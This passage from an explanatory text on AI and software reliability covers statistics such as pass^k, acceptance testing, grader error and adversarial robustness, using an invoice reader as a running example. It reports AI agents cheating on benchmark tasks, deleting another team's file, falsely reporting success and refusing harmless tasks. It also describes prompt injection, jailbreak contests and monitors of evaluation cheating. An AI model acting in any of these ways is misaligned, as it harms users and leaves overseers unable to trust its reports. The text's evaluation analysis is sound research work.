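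For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the most dangerous 1 in 100 each have at least a 10⁻⁶ probability of getting a harmful reply, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent k has fallen from 6 to 4, so it has been multiplied by two thirds. If the same happens with each further tenfold increase in requests, k would be 2.67 for the most dangerous request in 10,000, a probability of 0.2 percent, and 1.78 for the most dangerous in 100,000, a probability of 1.7 percent. Someone who sent that last request 60 times would probably get the harmful reply about once, while the worst request in the test would need around 10,000 attempts.

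The assumption in the fourth step comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues chose the one that leads to this rule.

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using between 100 and 1,000 requests to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time. It was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests instead of the ten highest. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

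A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is often enough to tell whether a behaviour will occur once a year or every day. The method has two main weaknesses. It depends on only ten measurements, so a different sample of test requests can change the forecast a good deal. It also assumes that test requests are of the same kind as real ones, but people trying to misuse a model may invent new kinds.

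The invoice company could adapt the idea to a rare and expensive error, such as reading 1,750 as 17,500. The frozen reader makes this error whenever it assigns the highest probability to the tenfold amount. A test of 5,000 invoices might contain no such error. But the company could record the probability the reader assigns to the tenfold amount on each page, and use the highest values to estimate how often the error would occur in a year's 3.65 million invoices.

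## What an average failure rate leaves out

Suppose the company is choosing between two invoice readers, both 99 percent accurate. One, the scattered reader, has a 1 percent chance of misreading any invoice, whoever sent it. The other, the clustered reader, misreads every invoice from one supplier, Brandt, and reads all the others correctly. Brandt sends 100 of the company's 10,000 daily invoices, so each reader makes about 100 errors a day.

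Brandt would much prefer the scattered reader, which misreads about one of Brandt's invoices each day instead of all 100. The other suppliers would prefer the clustered reader, because it never misreads theirs.

The clustered reader's errors are easier to notice. If clerks check a random 200 results a day, they will find about two errors with either reader, but the clustered reader's errors will all be on invoices from Brandt. Brandt will probably complain before the clerks see the pattern, which should take them a few days if they write down the supplier's name. If they only count errors, they will see an ordinary rate of 1 percent.

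Once the company knows the pattern, a clerk can enter Brandt's 100 invoices by hand, and no errors remain. With the scattered reader, a clerk would have to check all 10,000 pages to find the day's errors. But if those errors vary from run to run, the company can run the reader twice on each page and send the clerk only the pages where the two results differ. The clerk then checks about 200 pages a day and catches about 99 of the 100 misreadings. Running the clustered reader twice would produce the same wrong amounts both times.

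### Errors that fall on one group

The overall accuracy and a group's share of the cases set a limit on how badly the group can fare:

lowest possible accuracy for the group = 1 − (1 − overall accuracy) / group's share of cases

If a component is 99 percent accurate overall, its accuracy is at least 90 percent on a group that makes up 10 percent of the cases, and at least 50 percent on a group that makes up 2 percent. On a group that makes up 1 percent or less, such as Brandt's invoices, its accuracy could be as low as zero.

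In *Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of his textbook, Kästner gives a more serious example: a driverless train's obstacle detector could be 99.99 percent accurate on average and still consistently fail to detect wheelchair users. He argues that engineers can sensibly use probability for the train's steel axles, because axles break largely independently of one another. But a learned component's mistakes tend to recur, and they may correlate with features of the input that nobody has thought to check. Kästner therefore considers it dangerous to treat these mistakes as random, and he advises designers to assume that any single output may be wrong.

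As with deterministic software, the right probability depends on what the observer knows. The 0.01 percent figure is a fair estimate for an unknown obstacle but badly wrong once a person in a wheelchair is in view.

An AI agent's success rate can differ widely between types of task. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order, and checked whether the records were correct afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 32 percent of its attempts overall, but in 69 percent of retail attempts and only 8 percent of car insurance attempts. A car insurer that relied on the average would expect nearly four times as many successes as it would get.

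People's sense of difficulty is a poor guide to where a model will do badly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains short tasks that people typically solve in a minute or two, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. People were most accurate on tasks about pictures and least accurate on arithmetic and rule-following. The order was reversed for the 18 language models in the study, which scored 98 percent on arithmetic and rule-following and 83 percent on pictures. About three quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving an image.

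A cluster of errors can also be very narrow. Kelly and colleagues wrote four similar versions of each task. When one of the 12 best models failed on a task, it usually did so on only one version and solved the other three every time. A tester who tried just one version would have missed such a failure three times in four.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Accuracy also does not show whether a component would succeed again on the same task. If it has a chance p of succeeding on each try, and the tries are independent, then

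chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance of success on all k tries = pᵏ

Researchers write these measures as pass@k and pass^k. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) defines pass^k as the probability that all k repeated runs succeed. This equals pᵏ only when the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p.

Over a set of tasks, the result depends on how the failures are spread. Here are two agents that each succeed in 60 percent of their attempts:

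| Agent | One try | At least one of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Has a 60% chance on every task | 60% | 99% | 8% |

A programmer who can test several attempts and keep one that works would choose the agent with a 50% chance of succeeding at every task. A company that runs an agent unattended would probably choose the one that always succeeds at the same tasks, and give the other tasks to its staff.

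*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) found a milder version of this choice when it ran programming agents five times per task. Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once, against 36 for GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks on all five runs, against 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.1 varied most between runs of the same task, yet it had the most stable average score of any model because its good and bad runs on different tasks cancelled out. A stable average score is therefore weak evidence that an agent will perform consistently on the same task.

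The gap between the two measures is often large. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer with the help of GPT-5. The agent completed about 78 percent of its tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36 percent in all ten.

Li and colleagues ran each of their business tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 percent of attempts and completed 47.5 percent of the tasks all 20 times. If each attempt had an independent 66.5 percent chance of success, it would have completed only 0.03 percent of the tasks all 20 times, so its successes were heavily concentrated in tasks it could do every time. The open-weight model Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4 percent of attempts, 9 percentage points behind Claude Opus 5, but completed only 17.6 percent of the tasks all 20 times, 30 points behind.

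Kelly and colleagues ran every version of their tasks six times and estimated pass^4 from the results. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate is the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain no failure:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With five successes in six runs, 5 of the 15 possible selections of four runs leave out the failure, so pass^4 is one third.

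The strictest measure requires success on all 16 runs, four on each of the four versions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8 percent on single runs and 92.4 percent on this measure. If its failures had been independent, it would have scored only 70 percent. It scored higher because its few failures mostly recurred on the same versions. Its rate of passing all four runs of a single version (pass^4) confirms this, since at 97.5 percent it was almost as high as the single-run rate. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind on single runs but 29.4 points behind on all 16, partly because it sometimes refused harmless tasks. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from versions that a model failed on every run and half from versions with mixed results.

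These figures probably overstate how often the models fail on everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one earlier model had failed.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeating a task under the same conditions tests only one aspect of reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at how safety engineers judge aircraft, nuclear plants and other dangerous systems, and derived twelve measures in four dimensions for AI agents:

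| Dimension | What it covers | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with rewording, new data formats and faulty tools | Accuracy under the change / ordinary accuracy, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | 1 − average of (confidence − result)² |
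| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity |

In the consistency formula, p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. An early version gave zero to every task with mixed results, and the researchers corrected it after four readers pointed out the mistake. An agent can score high by failing consistently. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the research group's web page of results, the least accurate agent succeeds on 16.7 percent of tasks and still scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes.

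Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the rest.

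The researchers ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with 20 percent probability, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent how confident it was in its result. A language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules. During the project, the researchers found and closed three ways an agent could look up GAIA's answers instead of working them out, including by finding copies on the web.

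Recent models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rates, but they were not reliably better at predicting which tasks they would fail. An agent that reports 70 percent confidence on every task and succeeds on 70 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which results to check. Newer models were generally better at separating likely successes from likely failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest were worse.

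Consistency improved little. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they repeated it, and they tended to choose similar actions on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Most agents handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request.

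Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability, moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The gains look small partly because of the scale. The overall score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and since every agent scored at least 0.84 for robustness, a third of the score had little room to rise. On Princeton's web page, the overall scores run from 0.69 to 0.87. From the lowest-scoring agent to the highest, the shortfall from a perfect score falls by 58 percent, from 0.31 to 0.13, while the share of failed tasks falls by 70 percent. Reliability still lags behind accuracy on this comparison, but by much less than the overall scores suggest.

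The researchers list several limitations. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the researchers ran each with only one program for controlling the agent. The language model that judged safety can make mistakes. The researchers turned off random choice where they could, which may make the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are also older than those Kelly and colleagues tested.

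### Whether better models make these measures redundant

Rabanser and colleagues defend separate measures of reliability against the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model with 100 percent accuracy is perfectly consistent, but reply that current models are far from this on realistic tasks, and that two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

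Simple arithmetic shows how much room accuracy leaves for such differences. If an agent runs each task k times and succeeds in a share a of all the runs, then

1 − k × (1 − a) ≤ share of tasks with k successes ≤ a

If an agent runs each task five times with 99 percent accuracy overall, it succeeds every time on between 95 and 99 percent of the tasks. At 80 percent accuracy, the range is from 0 to 80 percent. The lower limit applies when no task has more than one failed run.

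Recent evidence gives the objection some support. *CausalDS* (2026) gave three models up to ten attempts at data-analysis tasks. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-6 Astra's success rate was nearly the same whether the test required one success or several in a row, while the rates for two weaker models differed widely. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, ranking the 18 models by single-run accuracy gives almost the same order as ranking them by success on all 16 runs.

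The measures still give different results on harder work. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, GPT-6 Astra solved fewer programming tasks than Claude Opus 5.5 but solved more of them on every attempt. Even in *CausalDS*, GPT-6 Astra's worst answers on range-estimation tasks became much worse with more attempts. So the objection holds for tasks that a model has nearly mastered, but agents usually attempt harder ones as well.

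Rabanser and colleagues also point out that consistency is not always desirable. Someone who asks for ideas ten times may be disappointed to get the same list each time.

### How much harm each failure does

A failure rate counts every failure equally. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two agents that manage files, each with an accuracy of 80 percent. One occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder, which takes a few seconds to correct. The other has twice deleted documents permanently and once overwritten a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild.

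To take account of severity, people can weight each kind of failure by the harm it does:

expected harm per use = sum over all kinds of failure of (probability × harm)

Suppose an ordinary misreading costs the invoice company 20 euros in staff time. Once in 100,000 invoices, the reader misplaces the decimal point on a large invoice, and the company overpays by 50,000 euros that it cannot recover.

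| Kind of failure | Probability | Harm | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary misreading | 0.999% | €20 | €0.20 |
| Large overpayment | 0.001% | €50,000 | €0.50 |
| Total | 1% | | €0.70 |

Only one misreading in a thousand leads to an overpayment, but overpayments account for 71 percent of the expected harm. If retraining the reader halves ordinary misreadings and doubles overpayments, accuracy rises from 99 to 99.5 percent, but the expected harm also rises, from €0.70 to €1.10 per invoice.

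Real agents with similar accuracy can differ in this way. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 percent of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 65.4 percent. The main problem was a change that left the records wrong, such as an update to the wrong customer's entry, in 2.0 percent of Claude Opus 5's failures and 8.3 percent of GPT-5.4's. These failures made up 0.7 percent and 2.9 percent of each agent's attempts, respectively. Such a failure is often worse than an unfinished task, particularly when the agent reports that it has succeeded.

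Expected harm is still an average, so it can hide a rare disaster. A 1 percent chance of losing 500 euros and a one-in-a-million chance of losing 5 million euros both have an expected harm of 5 euros per use. In 100,000 uses, the company would lose 500 euros about a thousand times and could budget for it. A single 5-million-euro loss might bankrupt the company, but a trial of 100,000 uses would have a 90 percent chance of recording no such loss.

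Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score for this reason. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1 percent. Their safety measure gives the most severe violations a weight of 1 and mild ones a weight of 0.25, so this agent would score 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. An agent that committed a mild violation in 4 percent of its tasks would get the same score. Including safety in the average would also have raised the overall score of all 15 agents on Princeton's web page. The researchers report safety separately and treat it as a hard constraint, so a good result elsewhere cannot offset any decline in safety.

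Weighting by harm also requires numbers that are often hard to get. The company can look up what an overpayment cost, but putting a figure on a supplier's lost trust would be much harder.

### When the mix of inputs changes

A component's accuracy can also change when its operational profile does. Suppose 95 percent of the company's invoices are typed and 5 percent are handwritten, and the reader gets 99.5 percent of the typed ones and 89.5 percent of the handwritten ones right:

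0.95 × 99.5 + 0.05 × 89.5 = 99.0 percent

The company then takes over a firm that buys from many small tradespeople, and the share of handwritten invoices rises to 30 percent:

0.70 × 99.5 + 0.30 × 89.5 = 96.5 percent

At the same volume, the reader now makes 350 errors a day instead of 100, although nobody has changed the reader and it handles each kind of page as well as before.

Because training favours common cases over rare ones, the National Academies expect error rates to rise when rare cases become common. They say this often happens when a hospital adopts a medical imaging system trained on data from a university hospital. The new hospital's patients may be very different, such as military veterans or people from rural areas.

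If the company knows the reader's accuracy on each kind of page, it can predict the effect of a new mix, as in the calculation above. It cannot predict the effect of adding a kind of page that was missing from both the training examples and the test. Kästner mentions a train's detector that recognises adults but not children or unicyclists, because neither appeared in its training pictures. Developers can add a program that looks for unfamiliar inputs, but the National Academies warn that such programs are never perfect either. A neural network tends to represent only the features that helped with its training task, so it may not represent what is new about an object.

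Agents also depend on the tools, files and web pages around them. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared 16 models on tasks with and without hazards added to these surroundings. With hazards, the average success rate of the five best models fell from 92.9 to 46.3 percent. The ranking also changed, with GPT-6 Astra rising from fifth to first and Gemini 3.8 Flash falling from third to eighth. Repeated attempts rarely made up the loss. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93 percent of the ordinary tasks in a single attempt, but it solved only 44 percent of the tasks with hazards at least once in four attempts.

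This drop is much larger than most agents showed when Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail or changed data formats. They note that they tried only some of the changes that agents meet in practice. The high robustness scores in their study may therefore partly reflect mild tests.

### Accuracy when someone is looking for failures

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody chooses inputs to cause a failure. A dishonest supplier who wanted the company to overpay would look for an invoice that the reader gets wrong in his favour, and once he had found one, he could send others like it. The reader's accuracy on ordinary invoices is a poor predictor of how long his search would take.

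Researchers measure robust accuracy, the share of test cases on which a component still gives the right answer when an attacker may alter the input within set limits. It is a worst-case measure, because a single successful alteration makes the case a failure. It can be far below ordinary accuracy. Kästner warns that a model with 99.99 percent accuracy in a normal test may be wrong most of the time under attack. The best robust accuracy on RobustBench in 2025 was just over 70 percent. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that no alteration of a certain kind will succeed, but their methods cover only narrow kinds of alteration and do not work for large networks.

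The same difference matters for filters that are supposed to block attacks. If a filter stops 99 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, then

chance that at least one of 300 attempts gets through = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95 percent

With a filter that stops 99.9 percent of attempts, an attacker needs only about 3,000 attempts for the same chance of success. Real attempts are not independent, however. An attacker who learns from each failure may need fewer than 300, while one who keeps sending near-copies of a blocked message may never succeed.

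In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because an attacker's job is to find the 1 percent of attacks that get through. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an AI assistant will read, such as an email, so that it acts against its user. Willison prefers designs that do not rely on recognising an attack, such as Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which uses fixed rules to control where information may go. For example, the assistant must ask the user before emailing a document to anyone the user's rules do not count as trusted. CaMeL's designers say that it does not fully solve the problem, and that users have to write and maintain the rules.

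In a later post, Willison (2025) rejects the common argument that a defence that works 99 percent of the time is worth having because no security measure is perfect. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older kind of attack on databases for which programmers have a complete remedy. If a programmer applies the remedy wrongly and somebody reports it, the programmer fixes the mistake and restores complete protection. Willison is asking for correctness, with each hole treated as a defect to repair.

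A stronger reply is available if the 99 percent filter is only one of several layers. Kästner notes that when a second model checks the first and the two are largely independent, they are much less likely to both be wrong. If two independent filters each stop 99 percent of attempts, only 1 attempt in 10,000 gets past both, and an attacker needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of success. That gives the defenders more time to notice the attacker. This calculation assumes independence, but two filters that rarely make the same mistake on ordinary messages may still share a weakness, and an attacker will look for it. Fixed limits, such as a maximum payment without a clerk's approval, do not depend on this assumption and restrict the harm when every filter fails.

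Some assistants already resist far more than 99 percent of attempts. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which about 2,000 people emailed an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret. None of their 6,000 attempts succeeded, whereas a defence that stopped 99 percent of independent attempts would have let about 60 through. However, the challenge tested only one assistant with one secret, and a criminal who hoped to steal millions could justify making many more attempts than the participants did.

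## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

Testers who want to improve a component look for inputs on which it fails. The failure rate on those inputs doesn't show how often the component will fail in use. To estimate that, testers need inputs like those it will receive in use. Zhao calls the search for failures debug testing and the measurement of the rate acceptance testing, and compares them to driving lessons and driving exams. An instructor has the learner repeat the manoeuvres that go wrong, while an examiner follows a set procedure that resembles everyday driving.

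### Why the share of failed tests is not the rate in use

The invoice company's testers might collect 200 difficult pages, such as faint, folded or handwritten ones, and find that the reader misreads 32 of them, or 16 percent. On 800 ordinary pages it makes 3 errors, or 0.375 percent. Altogether the reader has failed 35 of 1,000 tests, but it reached this 3.5 percent only because the testers made a fifth of the pages difficult. If difficult pages are just 4 percent of the invoices that arrive, the rate in use is

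0.04 × 16 + 0.96 × 0.375 = 1.0 percent

Reweighting of this kind lets one set of tests serve both purposes. Zhao warns that the tests must include every kind of input the claim covers. If they include no invoices in foreign languages, reweighting can't supply the missing results.

Ray and Thakkar give the example of a system that warns pilots when an aircraft is too close to the ground. If a tester finds a combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain where the warning comes too late, an aviation authority still needs to know how often that combination occurs in flight.

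People can easily mistake one kind of figure for the other in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's researchers ran 20 models on 25 scenarios they had written and averaged the share of runs in which each agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results ranging from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

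Gemini 3.8 Flash's 63 percent cheating rate is an average over the benchmark's scenarios, each of which counts for 4 percent of the score however common such situations are in a user's work. If 1 in 50 of a user's tasks offered a similar opportunity to cheat, and the agents behaved as they did in the benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat on about 1.3 percent of tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra on about 1 in 6,000. A user whose work mostly resembled the worst scenarios would see much higher rates. The benchmark is good evidence that one agent is more inclined to cheat than another in these situations, but it does not predict how often either will cheat for a particular user.

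Gray Swan's public contests are even further from ordinary use. In November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models to try to get past their safeguards, and 2.8 percent of the messages succeeded. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. Most users never try to get past a model's safeguards, so neither figure measures how often a model fails for them.

### The rule for tests without a failure

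An acceptance test starts from the failure rate that the company wants to rule out. If the true rate were p, and no test result affected another,

chance of n tests without a failure = (1 − p)ⁿ

A reader with a 1 percent error rate has a 37 percent chance of reading 100 random invoices correctly, so a clean result on 100 invoices is weak evidence that the rate is lower. The chance falls to 13 percent for 200 invoices and just below 5 percent for 299. After 299 clean tests, the company can claim with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. The number of tests for any other claim follows from setting the formula equal to 0.05:

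n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up

| Claim, with 95 percent confidence | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |

A handy approximation is that n clean tests support a claim of "below 3/n".

The 95 percent limits how often software with an unacceptable failure rate would pass, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. It is not the probability that the claim is true. If 100 sellers each submitted a reader with an error rate of exactly 1 percent, about 5 readers would pass the 299 tests, and the claim "below 1 percent" would be false for all 5.

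Requiring a perfect result also rejects many good readers. A reader with an error rate of 0.1 percent, ten times better than necessary, makes at least one error in 299 tests about a quarter of the time. The company can reduce this risk by allowing a few errors in a longer test:

| Errors allowed | Invoices needed for "below 1%" | Chance that a reader with a 0.1% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
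| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

The company has to choose one of these plans before it starts. If it repeats the 299-invoice test with new invoices until the reader passes, a reader with a 1 percent error rate has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. Some statistical methods let testers check results as they arrive and stop at any time. Ray and Thakkar use one, and prove that their stated range contains the true rate with the promised confidence whenever testing stops.

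### A prescribing pilot as an illustration

Suppose a health authority runs a pilot in which an AI issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, and the authority loosens the oversight in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions after the prescriptions are issued. From then on, physicians check only a weekly sample.

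Testing 100 prescriptions and finding no errors would support only the claim that the error rate is below 3 percent. Testing 500 and finding none would lower that limit to 0.6 percent. At a rate of 0.6 percent, about 60 of the next 10,000 patients would get a wrong prescription.

If physicians checked 20 random patients a week for a year and found no errors, they would add 1,040 clean cases, for a total of 1,540. That would be enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.2 percent, assuming that the physicians notice every error, the system stays the same, and later patients resemble the earlier ones.

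### The range around a measured rate

When a test does find errors, the company can calculate a range of plausible error rates. Suppose the reader makes 5 errors on 500 random invoices, a rate of 1 percent. With 95 percent confidence, the true rate is between about 0.3 and 2.3 percent. At 0.3 percent, 5 or more errors would occur only about 2.5 percent of the time, and at 2.3 percent, 5 or fewer would be just as unlikely.

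The company's original test found 50 errors on 5,000 invoices, which narrows the range for the error rate to about 0.7 to 1.3 percent. The invoice reader's "99 percent accuracy" is therefore compatible with about 74 to 132 errors a day. Halving such a range takes roughly four times as many tests.

### Tests that are not independent

These calculations assume that the test results are independent. Suppose the company tests 30 invoices from each of 10 suppliers, and the reader gets all 300 right. If the reader can handle either all invoices with a given supplier's layout or none of them, the 300 invoices count as only 10 independent tests, one for each layout. Ten tests without a failure support only the claim that the reader fails on fewer than 26 percent of layouts.

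Most real cases lie between complete dependence and none. To cover them, Salako and Zhao use a model with one more number, λ, the chance that a failure on one test is followed by a failure on the next. The chance of a clean result becomes

(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ) × p / (1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals p, a failure makes the next one no more likely, and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. If λ is larger, failures come in runs. A component can then have a long clean stretch simply because the test missed the bad runs. To rule out a failure rate of 1 percent, the company needs many more tests:

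| λ | Average length of a run of failures | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 299 |
| 50% | 2 | 591 |
| 90% | 10 | 2,956 |
| 100% | Unlimited | No number is enough |

In the last row, all the tests succeed or all of them fail, so a thousand results contain no more information than one.

Testers have many reasons to expect one result from a language model to depend on another. Zhao mentions that an early answer in a conversation affects later questions, and that separate requests may come from the same user, concern the same incident or draw on the same stored documents. Testers should therefore record where each conversation starts, the order of the requests and what the requests have in common, so that they can analyse related results as a group.

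Repeating a test has the same drawback. Gray Swan repeated each variant of its scenarios five times, and Faisal reports a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent around Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate of 4.1 percent. More repetitions would improve the estimate for those 25 scenarios but wouldn't show how the agent behaves in others.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Checking thousands of outputs takes a lot of staff time, so the invoice company might use a language model as the grader, which decides whether each of the reader's amounts is right. Suppose this grader catches 90 percent of the reader's errors but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the correct amounts. If the true error rate is 1 percent, the grader reports

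0.90 × 1 + 0.02 × 99 = 2.9 percent

On 10,000 invoices it flags 288 amounts, of which 90 are wrong and 198 are right. The reported rate is almost three times the true rate because false alarms outnumber the real cases, as with the fraud detector.

If the company knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, it can work backwards:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of errors the grader catches, and f is the share of correct outputs it wrongly flags. In this case, (2.88 − 2) / (90 − 2) gives 1.0 percent.

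The correction depends heavily on f. The company would calculate a true error rate of 1.6 percent if it believed f was 1.5 percent, 0.4 percent if it believed f was 2.5 percent, and a negative rate if it believed f was 3 percent. To measure f to within half a percentage point, clerks would have to check the grader's verdicts on about 3,000 correct amounts, which is enough checking to have measured the reader's error rate directly.

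Having clerks check only the flagged amounts would take less work. They would look at 288 pages and confirm 90 errors, which gives a rate of 0.9 percent. Dividing by 0.9, the share of errors the grader catches, raises this to 1.0 percent. But the company can learn that share only from errors found in another way, and if those are the easy ones to spot, it will overestimate the share.

Two government bodies have dealt with this problem when measuring how often AI models cheat in evaluations. NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported, but warns that its tool may have missed others. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, revised its automated monitor several times to reduce false alarms and estimated how many cases it misses by testing it on examples that people had found. AISI presents its rates as lower bounds, which is correct only if the monitor's remaining false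 alarms are fewer than the cases it misses.

Mistakes in the labels have a similar effect. If clerks entered the wrong amount for 0.5 percent of the test invoices, a perfect reader would appear to have an error rate of 0.5 percent. A second clerk can quickly check the 50 pages where the reader and the label disagree, but this will not reveal pages where both are wrong in the same way. Zhao similarly points out that agreement among several graders cannot reveal a bias they share.

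If the grader misses 10 percent of errors, the company needs 332 clean results instead of 299 to support "below 1 percent". False alarms are a bigger obstacle. If the grader wrongly flags 2 percent of correct amounts, even a perfect reader has only about a 1 in 400 chance of passing all 299 tests.

### Stating the uncertainty of a language-model evaluation

Zhao proposes that developers write down a precise claim before they test a language model. In Zhao's example, the model answers customers' questions about disputed bills. The developers count each whole conversation as one test, which is a serious failure if the model gives materially wrong advice, reveals private account details or falsely reports that it has settled the dispute. They will accept the service only if the upper limit on the rate of serious failures, at 95 percent confidence, is below 2.5 percent.

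Suppose the measured rate is 1.8 percent and the upper limit is 2.9 percent. The service does not pass, because the upper limit is above 2.5 percent. The true rate may still be low enough, but the developers have too little evidence that it is. If they had found the same rate in a larger test, with 36 serious failures in 2,000 independent conversations, the upper limit would have been about 2.4 percent and the service would have passed.

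Zhao recommends that developers also state which users, service version and grading rules the published result applies to, and set a date for reviewing it. They should include uncertainty about how people will use the service and how accurate the graders are, as well as the effect of chance in choosing the tests. A larger test reduces only the effect of chance. If the test questions are easier than the customers' questions, ten thousand of them will give a precise estimate of the failure rate, but it will be lower than the rate customers experience.

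The full procedure is still untested, but any developer could already adopt its simplest requirement, an upper limit alongside the measured rate.

### Rates too low to confirm by testing

Some systems need failure rates far below anything in the tables above. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite limits of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for civil aircraft and one in a trillion hours for a processor that controls urban trains. They do not consider the aircraft limit excessive. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

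Such a rate would take too long to confirm by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. Confirming the rate under the rule for clean tests would take three times as long.

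Driving has the same problem at a less extreme rate. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation started from the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles without a death

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. By then the company would probably have replaced the software, and the new version would need its own evidence.

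Repairing each defect as it appears does not solve the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini examined test records from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing had exposed the defects that caused frequent failures early, so later defects took longer to find and repairing them made less difference. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend from another program and calculated that developers would have to remove 23 defects to reach the failure rate required for flight. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

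The main exception is a system that people rarely use but can test quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to see the first failure after about 16 months of testing, even if the chance of failure in ten hours of use is one in a billion. They add that someone also has to check whether each output is right, which may take much longer than running the program.

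Analysing the code can also reduce the number of tests needed. Ray and Thakkar combined proof with random testing. Their method needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than random testing alone in experiments on programs whose failures were rare and confined to a few kinds of input. Their tool works on programs with whole-number inputs and simple arithmetic, so it might suit the tax function but could not analyse the reader.

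### What earlier evidence can add

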